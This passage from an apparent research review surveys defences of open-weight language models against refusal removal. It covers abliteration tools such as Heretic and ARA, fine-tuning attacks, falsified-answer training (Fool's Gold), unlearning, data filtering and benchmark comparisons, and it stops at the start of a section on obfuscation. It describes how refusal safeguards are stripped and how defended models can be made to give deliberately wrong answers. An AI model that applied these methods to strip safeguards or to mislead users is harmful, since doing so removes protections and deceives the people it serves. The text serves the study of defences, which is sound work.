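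Attackers may also have another source of information. Russinovich excludes those who already hold verified answers, since they have what the defence is meant to deny them, but he tested an attacker who fine-tunes the defended Qwen3-14B on unverified answers from a public model of another family. This reduced fatal flaws from 83% to 30% and raised the share of correct critical details from 16% to 38%. The same training with deliberately falsified answers repaired nothing, so the improvement came from the information in the answers.

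Russinovich replies that the repaired model is still worse than an undefended model that nobody has fine-tuned, giving fully usable answers 6.8% of the time compared with 15.4%. This is a fair measure of what the attacker loses. But the undefended model also fell to 38% correct details after the same fine-tuning, so by that measure the remaining loss comes from the repair data, not the defence. An attacker with access to an unprotected model also has little reason to repair this one unless it can provide information the other can't. Fool's Gold is therefore most useful for a model whose dangerous knowledge exceeds that of every unprotected model available.

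Like DDO, Fool's Gold is pointless if an undefended checkpoint is public, so Russinovich proposes it only for the first release of a new model or a new level of capability. All the models in his experiments already had public undefended versions, which served as stand-ins for unreleased originals. A developer using the method would have to keep the original secret indefinitely.

### False answers that cause harm

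A procedure that fails may still be dangerous, because a wrong detail could injure the person who follows it, or people nearby, in a way that the correct version would not. Russinovich had 1,408 of the training decoys assessed, and 8.8% appeared likely to increase the hazard. In a separate audit of 448 answers from attacked models, the figure was 6.9% for defended models and 1.3% for answers that undefended models got wrong by accident.

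He does not claim to have solved this problem. One training run screened out answers that appeared more hazardous, but most of the other models were assessed only after training. He says safe deployment would need stronger independent checks on the false answers, and he has not released any of the defended models.

Some of the people at risk never meant to attack anything. Many people download abliterated models because they dislike unnecessary refusals, and they may not know that the original had this defence. It could make even the answers to their ordinary questions less accurate. When both versions of gpt-oss-20b were attacked, the defended one scored about ten percentage points lower than the undefended one on questions about harmless laboratory protocols. Evaluators who remove refusal to measure a model's dangerous abilities could also get misleading results.

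The falsification spreads to other kinds of harmful request. On requests for procedures outside the chemical and biological fields used in training, 84% of the attacked Qwen3-14B's answers had fatal flaws, compared with 21% without the defence. This widens the protection, but it also means the developer can't check every kind of false answer in advance.

Russinovich proposes releasing the model with a notice and a signal of its origin, to warn people that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods. Such a warning needn't weaken the defence, since it doesn't identify the wrong answers. But anyone who alters and republishes the model can remove the notice, and the people who download those copies need it most. The training method could also help someone build a model that misleads its users under conditions the builder chooses.

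### Models that lose their abilities when attacked

Other researchers have tried to make an attacked model useless by destroying its general abilities. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model to be hard to adapt to harmful purposes but still adaptable to its intended one. The researchers aimed to supplement access restrictions by increasing the computing power, data and skill that harmful adaptation requires.

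SEAM, the defence that sets the training gradients for harmful and harmless text against each other, develops this idea for language models. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) added a term that moves the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. Before any attack, the defence lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four tests of general ability only from 51.6% to 50.8%. The strongest fine-tuning attack reduced the average to below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. When the researchers left out the term that sets the gradients against each other, attacks no longer destroyed the model's abilities, so that term appears to cause the damage.

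Wang and colleagues count the defence as broken if the model scores above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% for general ability. They report that no attack in their main comparison broke it. But in a separate test on categories of harm that the defence hadn't trained on, the weakest attack broke it by this definition, leaving the model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% general ability. The defence still reduced harmfulness, since the undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack.

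Abliteration, which follows neither gradient, caused no such collapse. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated a SEAM model with 8 billion parameters, its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63% to 61.5%.

Fine-tuning can avoid this kind of trap too. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers want a model that is both harmful and useful, so they can train for both at once. The researchers attacked two other self-destructing defences, CTRAP and SDD, on three models each. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.23 to 0.38 with CTRAP and by about 0.7 with SDD, while average ability changed by less than 0.03. They measured these increases from the defended model before the attack, so the figures don't show how much protection remained compared with an undefended model under the same attack. The researchers also argue that SEAM has the same weakness,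 but they did not test it. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack that included a term for preserving harmless abilities.

Attackers who see a model collapse know that something has gone wrong, and they can go back to the original weights and try a gentler method. Falsified answers give them much less warning. But Russinovich did not test Fool's Gold against the attack that Zloczower and colleagues used. His method also leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. The defended models did as well as the originals on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

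## The case for protecting the knowledge or the weights instead

Some researchers think refusal is the wrong thing to defend, because hiding, hardening or falsifying it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. They would either keep that knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains little by removing refusal, or keep the weights away from people who might misuse them.

### Filtering the training data

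O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after removing text about biological threats from the training data. To avoid working with real weapons information, they used related but fairly harmless science, such as virology and methods for modifying viruses. The biology part of WMDP tests this material.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the flagged documents and returned those it classified as harmless to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.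 Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. They took care over the biology tests, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right. The filtered models did no better than chance when the test didn't show them the possible answers together.

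The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. RepNoise and TAR had failed this kind of test, which suggests that filtering keeps knowledge out of the model, while those methods only suppressed it.

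However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. This is less reassuring for models that can combine many documents and plan from them, which models of this size do poorly.

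### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. Finding suitable text may be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions, which are a substitute for material on real weapons, cost more than $200,000 to make, and accurate material on real weapons should be harder to collect. But some of the text that a filter removes from a web corpus is still on the web.

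Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, and developers of some open biological models have left out viral sequences as a safeguard. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the decline was on retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

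Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, full recovery took between $47 and $79 of compute. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to rise enormously to deter anyone who already has the data.

Larger models seem to lose more from filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical words and phrases from the model. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Yet larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Filtering can therefore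 remove more of a model's knowledge without making that knowledge proportionally harder to restore.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, which avoids the cost of training a new one. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations on forbidden text move towards a fixed random vector u. For the activation h at each token of that text, it minimises

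‖h − c · u‖²

where c sets the length of the target. A second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how easily attackers can reverse this unlearning. Fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. A second attack, which closely resembles abliteration, removed certain directions from the residual stream. This returned the model's accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. RMU had only hidden the knowledge, so removing those directions was enough to recover it.

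Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along most others. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along the high-variance directions, which many texts share, so fine-tuning on related text soon changes them back. In a simplified model of training, they derive

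share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k · variance · attack steps)

where k is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore aims the change at low-variance directions.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. After unlearning a set of cybersecurity facts, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, so that any recovery would come from knowledge still in the model. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, and 65.1% on MMLU.

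| Method | After unlearning | After the attack | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values, and CIR removes high-variance components from each training update. The best combination improves greatly on RMU, but adding MCU alone to RMU achieved almost nothing, so much of the improvement comes from the other two techniques. The figures also come from only one kind of fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the method would work against other attacks.

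### Suppressing knowledge during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved the suppression into the original training. They filtered out medical documents, then used the most medical ones as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form,

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on permitted text

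suppression step: new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the error on medical text

They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one at predicting such articles. The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
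| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model. On medical exam questions, DETER also no longer outperformed token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

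Document filtering looks far weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a model predicts the next word of medical articles, which depends on the articles' style as well as their facts, while *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions. The models also differed in size and training. Because of these differences, neither figure can serve as a general estimate of how long filtering lasts.

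### Keeping the weights out of reach

A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model only through a website or programming interface. The developer can then screen requests, check customers' identities and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version after an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

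Hosting hides the weights from users but not from the developer's staff or from someone who breaks into the servers. It doesn't stop attacks that use only prompts. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used such services to remove safeguards. Hosting also requires ordinary users to send their data to the provider and depend on it to keep the service running.

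Trusted hardware extends this control to computers the developer doesn't own. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. The processor uses a key built in by its manufacturer to prove that it is genuine and running approved software, and the developer then releases the decryption key to the sealed area. The customer sees the prompts and answers but not the weights. With suitable software, the customer can also hide the prompts from the developer.

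This arrangement requires compatible chips, a system for managing keys, and trust in the manufacturer, and it slows the model somewhat. It is weakest against people with physical access to the machine, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors. If one customer extracts the weights, they can spread like those of any open model. Cryptographic obfuscation aims for similar secrecy without special chips.

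Neither hosting nor trusted hardware suits a model that people should be free to download and modify. To change the weights in any way they like, people need to be able to read them, which also lets them make copies. A developer could allow fine-tuning inside the trusted hardware, but it would have to decide which changes to permit, and the model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

### Separating dangerous knowledge into modules

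*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that combines removing knowledge with controlling access to it. GRAM adds small modules to the feed-forward part of each layer, with one set for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from it only part of the time. The developer can later delete the virology modules, which removes much of the model's virology knowledge.

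In models with 800 million parameters, deleting modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only the virology modules kept, GRAM again stayed close to filtering. It also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When half the training data had no subject labels, the model without its modules did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The model without its modules therefore kept a lot of ability, although part of it is general skill with language.

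A developer could host the complete model for approved users and publish the version without the sensitive modules. People would get open weights for most purposes, and only the complete version would need strong security. Roland and colleagues haven't shown how well the separation holds after a developer trains the model to follow instructions.

### The replies from those who defend refusal

Tamper-resistance training can help a model that a developer has already trained, whereas filtering cannot. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) applied such training to ten existing open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. A second network learns to generate harmful changes to the weights, and the model learns to stay safe despite them. The paper reports that this reduced harmfulness by up to 78% compared with ordinary safety training, while general ability fell by less than 0.5%.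 These results come from the people who developed the method, and published claims of this kind have often failed under outside testing. This argument for tamper-resistance training is reasonable for a developer that has trained a model and not yet released it, but the training doesn't help with models already in public hands.

The objection about dual-use knowledge is stronger. A developer can't filter out programming to prevent malware without ruining one of the model's most valuable uses, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Even in medicine, the damage spreads to neighbouring subjects. In the largest DETER model, error rose by 4.09 on medicine questions, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general knowledge. Roland and colleagues also accept that clean separation may be impossible where abilities overlap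 heavily.

Other harms require little specialist knowledge. A model that can write a polite email can also write a threatening or fraudulent one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. They found no consistent resistance to fine-tuning in models trained on data filtered for toxic text. Casper and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which filtering out technical knowledge was ineffective for gpt-oss.

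Restricting access also gives up benefits that refusal's defenders want to keep. Open weights let outsiders study models, adapt them and avoid depending on a few companies. The discovery of the refusal direction relied on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues discuss a compromise called staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. This delays an irreversible decision but doesn't protect the weights once they are published.

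### Matching the protection to the harm

Filtering is best suited to weapons knowledge that is rare in the training data and hard to collect again. It does little against fraud, harassment or most malware, where a released model's only protection is its refusals and any hardening applied to them. Hosted access protects against all these harms as long as the weights stay secure and the provider's screening works.

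Filtering and refusal can also support each other. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained on data without medical documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Refusal is useful even in a model that lacks the knowledge, because the model may otherwise give a confident wrong answer, as when one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

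Such mistakes resemble the false answers that Fool's Gold produces deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding falsehoods to filtered training data, using biology papers rewritten with incorrect content, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In many cases the models' scores on the biological threat questions went up.

Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model worked better. The model resisted questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and it became more resistant to attacks that disturb the activations. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

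## Whether defences have gained ground on attacks since 2024

No defence described so far stops every attacker who holds the weights, whether it protects refusal or the harmful knowledge that refusal withholds. That alone does not show whether defences are catching up with attacks or falling further behind.

In an arms race, each side changes its methods in response to the other, the effort required rises, and no move is decisive. But attackers and defenders can also improve independently. If attackers automated their tools to save themselves work while defenders tried new kinds of training, their publications would alternate much as in an arms race, so dates alone can't establish one. Better evidence would be developers saying they built a method to defeat an earlier one, or a test in which it defeats that method.

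### The moves so far

In 2024 attackers measured one refusal direction and removed it by a fixed procedure. Young reviews the attacks that followed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, an automated search tool, in 2025. In November of that year, Piras and colleagues described a method that sorts the activations of harmful requests into groups and removes several directions derived from those groups. In 2026 Weidmann added to Heretic a weight edit called arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which doesn't estimate a refusal direction.

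| Date | Side | Move | What it responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Attack | Arditi and colleagues remove a single refusal direction | Ordinary refusal training |
| September 2024 | Defence | Yu and colleagues train models to refuse without that direction (ReFAT) | Removal of the direction |
| 2025 | Defence | Abu Shairah and colleagues lengthen refusals, and Xie and colleagues suppress the direction at random during training (DeepRefusal) | Removal of the direction |
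| 2025 | Attack | Weidmann automates the search for an edit (Heretic) | The manual work of abliteration |
| November 2025 | Attack | Piras and colleagues remove several directions | The limits of removing one |
| 2026 | Attack | Weidmann stops estimating a direction (ARA) | Newer models on which older edits worked poorly |
| August 2026 | Defence | Truong disguises the refusal signal (AMRA), and Russinovich falsifies the answers (Fool's Gold) | Abliteration |
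| September 2026 | Defence | Muhamed and colleagues add decoys (DDO) | Abliteration, including Heretic |
| Late 2026 | Defence | Brugere and colleagues make harmful and harmless requests harder to separate (INSEP) | Attackers who measure the direction again |

Defenders have clearly been responding to attackers. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DDO all simulate removing the refusal direction during training. Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO against Heretic. Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP against attackers who measure the refusal direction again.

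Attacks developed in response to defences are harder to find. Brugere and colleagues list seven abliteration attacks and the models they were tested on. The developers of six tested them only on undefended models. Piras and colleagues also tested theirs on Circuit Breakers, a general defence that wasn't designed against abliteration. Brugere and colleagues credit this attack with breaking Circuit Breakers where removing a single direction had failed, but in their own tests it did no better than standard abliteration. They add that researchers seldom test an attack and a defence from the same year against each other.

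Kuo and colleagues successfully abliterated models protected by TAR and SEAM. Attackers already had this technique, so those defences did not force attackers to change their methods.

ARA is a more ambiguous case. Young quotes Weidmann as reporting that direction-based removal works poorly on the latest models. Weidmann was therefore reacting to resistance in released models, which their developers may not have intended. ARA appeared in the same year as AMRA and DDO, probably by coincidence. It might still defeat both, because it doesn't need the estimate that they corrupt. Young recommends testing such defences against methods like ARA.

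Some defences also seem to have been developed in parallel. Truong published AMRA in August 2026, and Muhamed and colleagues published DDO in September. Brugere and colleagues mention a third defence from the same period, Bait-and-Recover, which also tampers with the model's internal refusal signals. The three groups were working on similar ideas, probably in response to the same two-year-old attack rather than to each other or to anything new.

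Attackers may have had little reason to respond to the defences. If abliterated copies of essentially every popular model appear within days, as Russinovich reports, the existing tools already do what their users want. Tool developers would have more reason to study a defence once a popular model used it. Their lack of response so far is therefore weak evidence that the defences are strong.

In the meantime, defenders have had to attack their own defences. Russinovich tried five variants of abliteration on the Qwen3-14B model protected by Fool's Gold, and between 91% and 96% of its answers still had fatal flaws. He also looked for a direction that would switch off the false answers. Even when he used the judge's verdicts to find candidates, removing them worked at most about 0.09 better than removing random directions. Muhamed and colleagues found a serious weakness in their own defence when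 repeated measurement restored most of the attack's success. Such tests are valuable, but an outsider who wanted the defence to fail might try things its developer hadn't considered.

### What each side pays

Attackers now use more computing power than in 2024, though still very little. Arditi and colleagues edited a 70-billion-parameter model for less than five dollars. In Young's tests on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, an automated search on one high-end graphics processor took a median of 18 minutes with direction-based methods and 81 minutes with ARA. Brugere and colleagues found that Heretic took 4 to 21 times as long as standard abliteration.

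Attacks now require less skill. Muhamed and colleagues say that using Heretic requires no expertise in machine learning, and Brugere and colleagues report more than 5,000 published models made with it. Models also lose little of their ability when attacked. Across the 42 main edited models in Young's study, average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points.

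The time needed to apply a defence has gone both up and down. DDO takes minutes where ReFAT takes hours, while Fool's Gold took about 30 hours on one large model. Neither attacks nor defences have required steadily more resources, as they would in an arms race.

### Seven defences under five attacks

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of abliteration defences so far, testing INSEP against six others. Three of these, ReFAT, AMRA and ART, target abliteration. The other three, Circuit Breakers, LAT and Booster, protect models more generally. Booster was designed to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

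The researchers applied every defence to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, except for AMRA on Phi-4, whose structure it didn't fit. They attacked each defended model with standard abliteration, a variant that adds an offset to the edit, the several-direction method of Piras and colleagues, Heretic and prefilling. They trained each defence three times per model, then ran three of the attacks three times and the other two once on each trained version, which gave 33 measurements of harm for each pair of model and defence.

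Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for how far the attacked model complied with forbidden requests. A model can score low by refusing those requests, but also by producing gibberish, changing the subject or refusing every request. One ART model answered a request for hacking instructions by saying it didn't understand but was happy to help. Brugere and colleagues followed up 163 evasive replies by asking the model to continue or repeating the request. None of the follow-ups produced a harmful answer, so the low harm score was accurate, but the model was damaged, and 159 of the follow-ups produced the same evasion word for word.

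To penalise such damage, the researchers combined harm with measures of quality:

composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of the undefended model's MMLU score retained, at most 1)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that answer the question asked. Taking the lowest of the three measures means that a low rate of over-refusal cannot make up for gibberish.

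AMRA on Gemma-2-2B shows the effect. The defended model's average harm was 0.007, but only 17% of its replies were direct, and its MMLU score fell from 0.582 to 0.285. Its composite is therefore 0.993 × 0.170 × 0.49, or about 0.08. The undefended model's average harm was about 40 times as high, at 0.283, but its composite was 0.66 because its replies were almost always usable. The defended model therefore ranks higher on harm alone but lower on the composite.

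The table gives averages across the models. The second column of scores uses the harm caused by the attack that worked best on each model instead of average harm. This is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

| Defence | Composite, average attack | Composite, strongest attack | Harm, all attacks | Harm, standard abliteration | Harm, Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
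| Circuit Breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.571 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 0.368 | 0.371 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.436 | 0.506 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 | 0.353 | 0.645 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 | 0.455 | 0.820 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.215 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm and the lowest average composite. Every defence except INSEP scored worse than no defence on at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. On six models, at least one other defence had lower harm than INSEP, but always by degrading the model. For example, LAT reduced harm to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B but refused about 87% of harmless requests.

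INSEP's lead is large, but its developers ran the comparison and chose the composite. They rebuilt ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the published descriptions because none had public code. In Truong's own earlier comparison, AMRA did better overall than four other defences, although one of them, AlphaSteer, kept more refusal on Gemma-2-9B after the attack.

A defence's score also depends heavily on its settings. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 configurations of each of five defences. The best AMRA model they reported scored 0.743, compared with 0.416 at the default settings and 0.471 for the undefended model in the main test. Circuit Breakers rose from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP rose from 0.864 to 0.949 and still scored highest, but the default results understate how well its rivals can perform when carefully tuned. Each tuned score comes from a single training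 run.

The attacks may also have been easier for INSEP to resist because they measured the refusal direction with prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training prompts. In a smaller check on Llama-3.2-1B with unrelated prompts, harm was still only 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the undefended model. INSEP did less well on Mistral 7B, where harm under standard abliteration was 0.32. The comparison also leaves out DDO, so these results do not show whether INSEP or the decoys work better.

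All this progress disappears when the attacker retrains the model. In the Llama-3.2-1B test where harmful fine-tuning undid INSEP, the models protected by each of the seven defences all ended with harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's, and four scored higher.

### Older and newer releases

Young asked whether refusal has become harder to remove from the models that developers release. He compared five pairs of models, each made up of an older model and a newer one released 9 to 23 months later. The models in four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair consisted of smaller Qwen models.

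He edited every model with ARA and with three direction-based methods (four for the small pair). Each search made 100 attempts, from which he chose the edit that left the fewest refusals while keeping changes to the model's replies to harmless requests below a fixed limit. He then tested the edited models on 972 held-out harmful requests and used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to identify refusals.

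The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, before and after the edits. A positive number after an edit means more refusal survived in the newer model.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based methods | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
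| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After ARA, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Mistral's newer model refused far more than its predecessor before editing, but editing removed that advantage.

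The OLMo pair is the best evidence that removal has become harder. The two original models refused at almost the same rate, but direction-based edits left much more refusal in the newer one. Young suggests that more varied refusal openings could be the reason, but did not measure this. Labunets studied that mechanism in a small OLMo model. The resistance did not extend to other methods. ARA reduced refusal in Olmo-3.1-32B from 84% to 11%, and a copy that someone else had altered and published refused 0.7% of the requests.

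Gemma-4-31B still refused 90% of the requests after the simplest direction-based edit, about the same as before, but only 0.6% after ARA. An auditor who tried only the simple edit would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to alter.

Some resistance may be an unintended effect of architecture. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a rescaling step follows each attention or feed-forward output and restores part of the direction that the edit removed. When Young corrected one method for this, refusal fell by a further 20 points on Gemma-4-31B but only 4 points on its predecessor. The correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average ability by 21 points. In the OLMo pair, the newer model kept 57 points more refusal than the older one under the corrected method, so the rescaling doesn't explain most of that difference.

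### How much the release comparison can bear

Young ran each search only once on the four larger pairs. This is a serious limitation for ARA, where each pair's result rests on one run per model. When he repeated the searches on the small pair with a different random starting point, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point difference after ARA disappeared. He allowed for this kind of variation in two ways, and only the increase for OLMo under direction-based methods stood out both times.

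The fixed search budget also makes the models look harder to alter than they are. Young evaluated eight altered models published by others, and four of them refused less than his best edit of the same model. On Qwen3.8-27B, the best public copy refused 1.4% of requests and Young's best refused 14.0%. These public copies differed more from the originals in their ordinary output, but their average ability changed by no more than a point.

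Some conclusions depended on which requests were tested. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 requests himself, all of them for malicious code. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on those 200 requests but 7 points less on the public test sets, so Gemma's apparent increase came entirely from the malicious-code requests.

Nobody has checked WildGuard's verdicts on edited models against human judgements. The organisation behind WildGuard also develops OLMo, and the training data for both OLMo releases include prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The OLMo increase was 32 points with a second automatic judge, instead of 37, so the result doesn't depend on WildGuard alone. Refusal rates also don't measure whether the answers a model does give are useful to an attacker. A separate classifier labelled 75% of those answers from the larger edited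 models as harmful.

Even a precise result would not show whether deliberate defences work. The newer models differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training, and any of these could make an edit more or less effective.

### What a fair test over time would need

The record since 2024 only partly fits the definition of an arms race. Neither side has made a decisive move, but most of the demonstrable responses come from defenders, and attackers have not needed many more resources. Defences have improved against the attacks their developers prepared for, but these data don't show that defences have gained ground on attackers who can choose any method. Removing refusal from popular models has not become uniformly harder.

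A better test would run attacks and defences from different years against each other on the same models. Brugere and colleagues report part of such a comparison. Harm on undefended models rose from 0.455 with standard abliteration to 0.820 with Heretic, so attackers made a large gain within about a year. INSEP held harm to about 0.08 under both attacks. But Weidmann built Heretic before INSEP existed, and INSEP's developers knew about Heretic when they ran their tests. The results don't include an attack built specifically to defeat INSEP. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison each year, testing new attacks on both old and new defences.

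The test should also measure the cost of a successful attack. If the cheapest way to get a working model that doesn't refuse requests cost $10 against this year's best defence and $1,000 against the best defence two years later, defenders would have gained ground. If the cost stayed at $10, they would not have, even if each new defence had withstood every attack its developers tried. The cost should include failed attempts and the work of adapting the attack to the defence.

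A developer could separate the effect of a defence from other changes by training two versions of the same model, one with the defence and one without, and letting independent teams attack both. The undefended version would have to stay private. The teams should be free to use fine-tuning as well as abliteration, since fine-tuning defeated all seven defences. Each defence should also be tuned with equal effort, preferably by its own developers.

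Young proposes a minimum standard for audits of released models: at least one direction-based method and one like ARA, each run at least twice, with requests from more than one source, at least two automatic judges and checks for lost ability. He also recommends that, for each pair, people label about 100 replies on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. A hundred labels would estimate an error rate near 10% to within about six percentage points, which is enough to test a difference the size of OLMo's but not one the size of Mistral's.

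## Whether anything can be provably hidden in a model's weights

Tests only show how a defence performs against attacks already tried. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could break a scheme, by any method, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. A proof of this kind for refusal would settle much of the dispute between defenders and sceptics. The nearest results concern ordinary programs and simple neural networks, and they limit what each side can claim.

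### What perfect hiding would mean

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it runs the same but its code reveals nothing more than its outputs do. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, defined this precisely. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P) and must meet three conditions:

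- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P, so the cost stays manageable as programs grow.
- Anything that someone can efficiently learn from the code of O(P), they could also learn efficiently by running P and looking at its outputs.

The third condition makes the program a "virtual black box". Someone who held a model obfuscated this way would learn no more from its code than a customer of a hosted service learns from its replies, so they could not measure a residual stream or remove a refusal direction.

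Even this would not make refusal secure, because attackers could still search for prompts that get past it. They could also use prefilling if the obfuscated program only predicts the next token. To prevent that, the program would have to take a whole request and return a finished reply.

### Why no method works for every program

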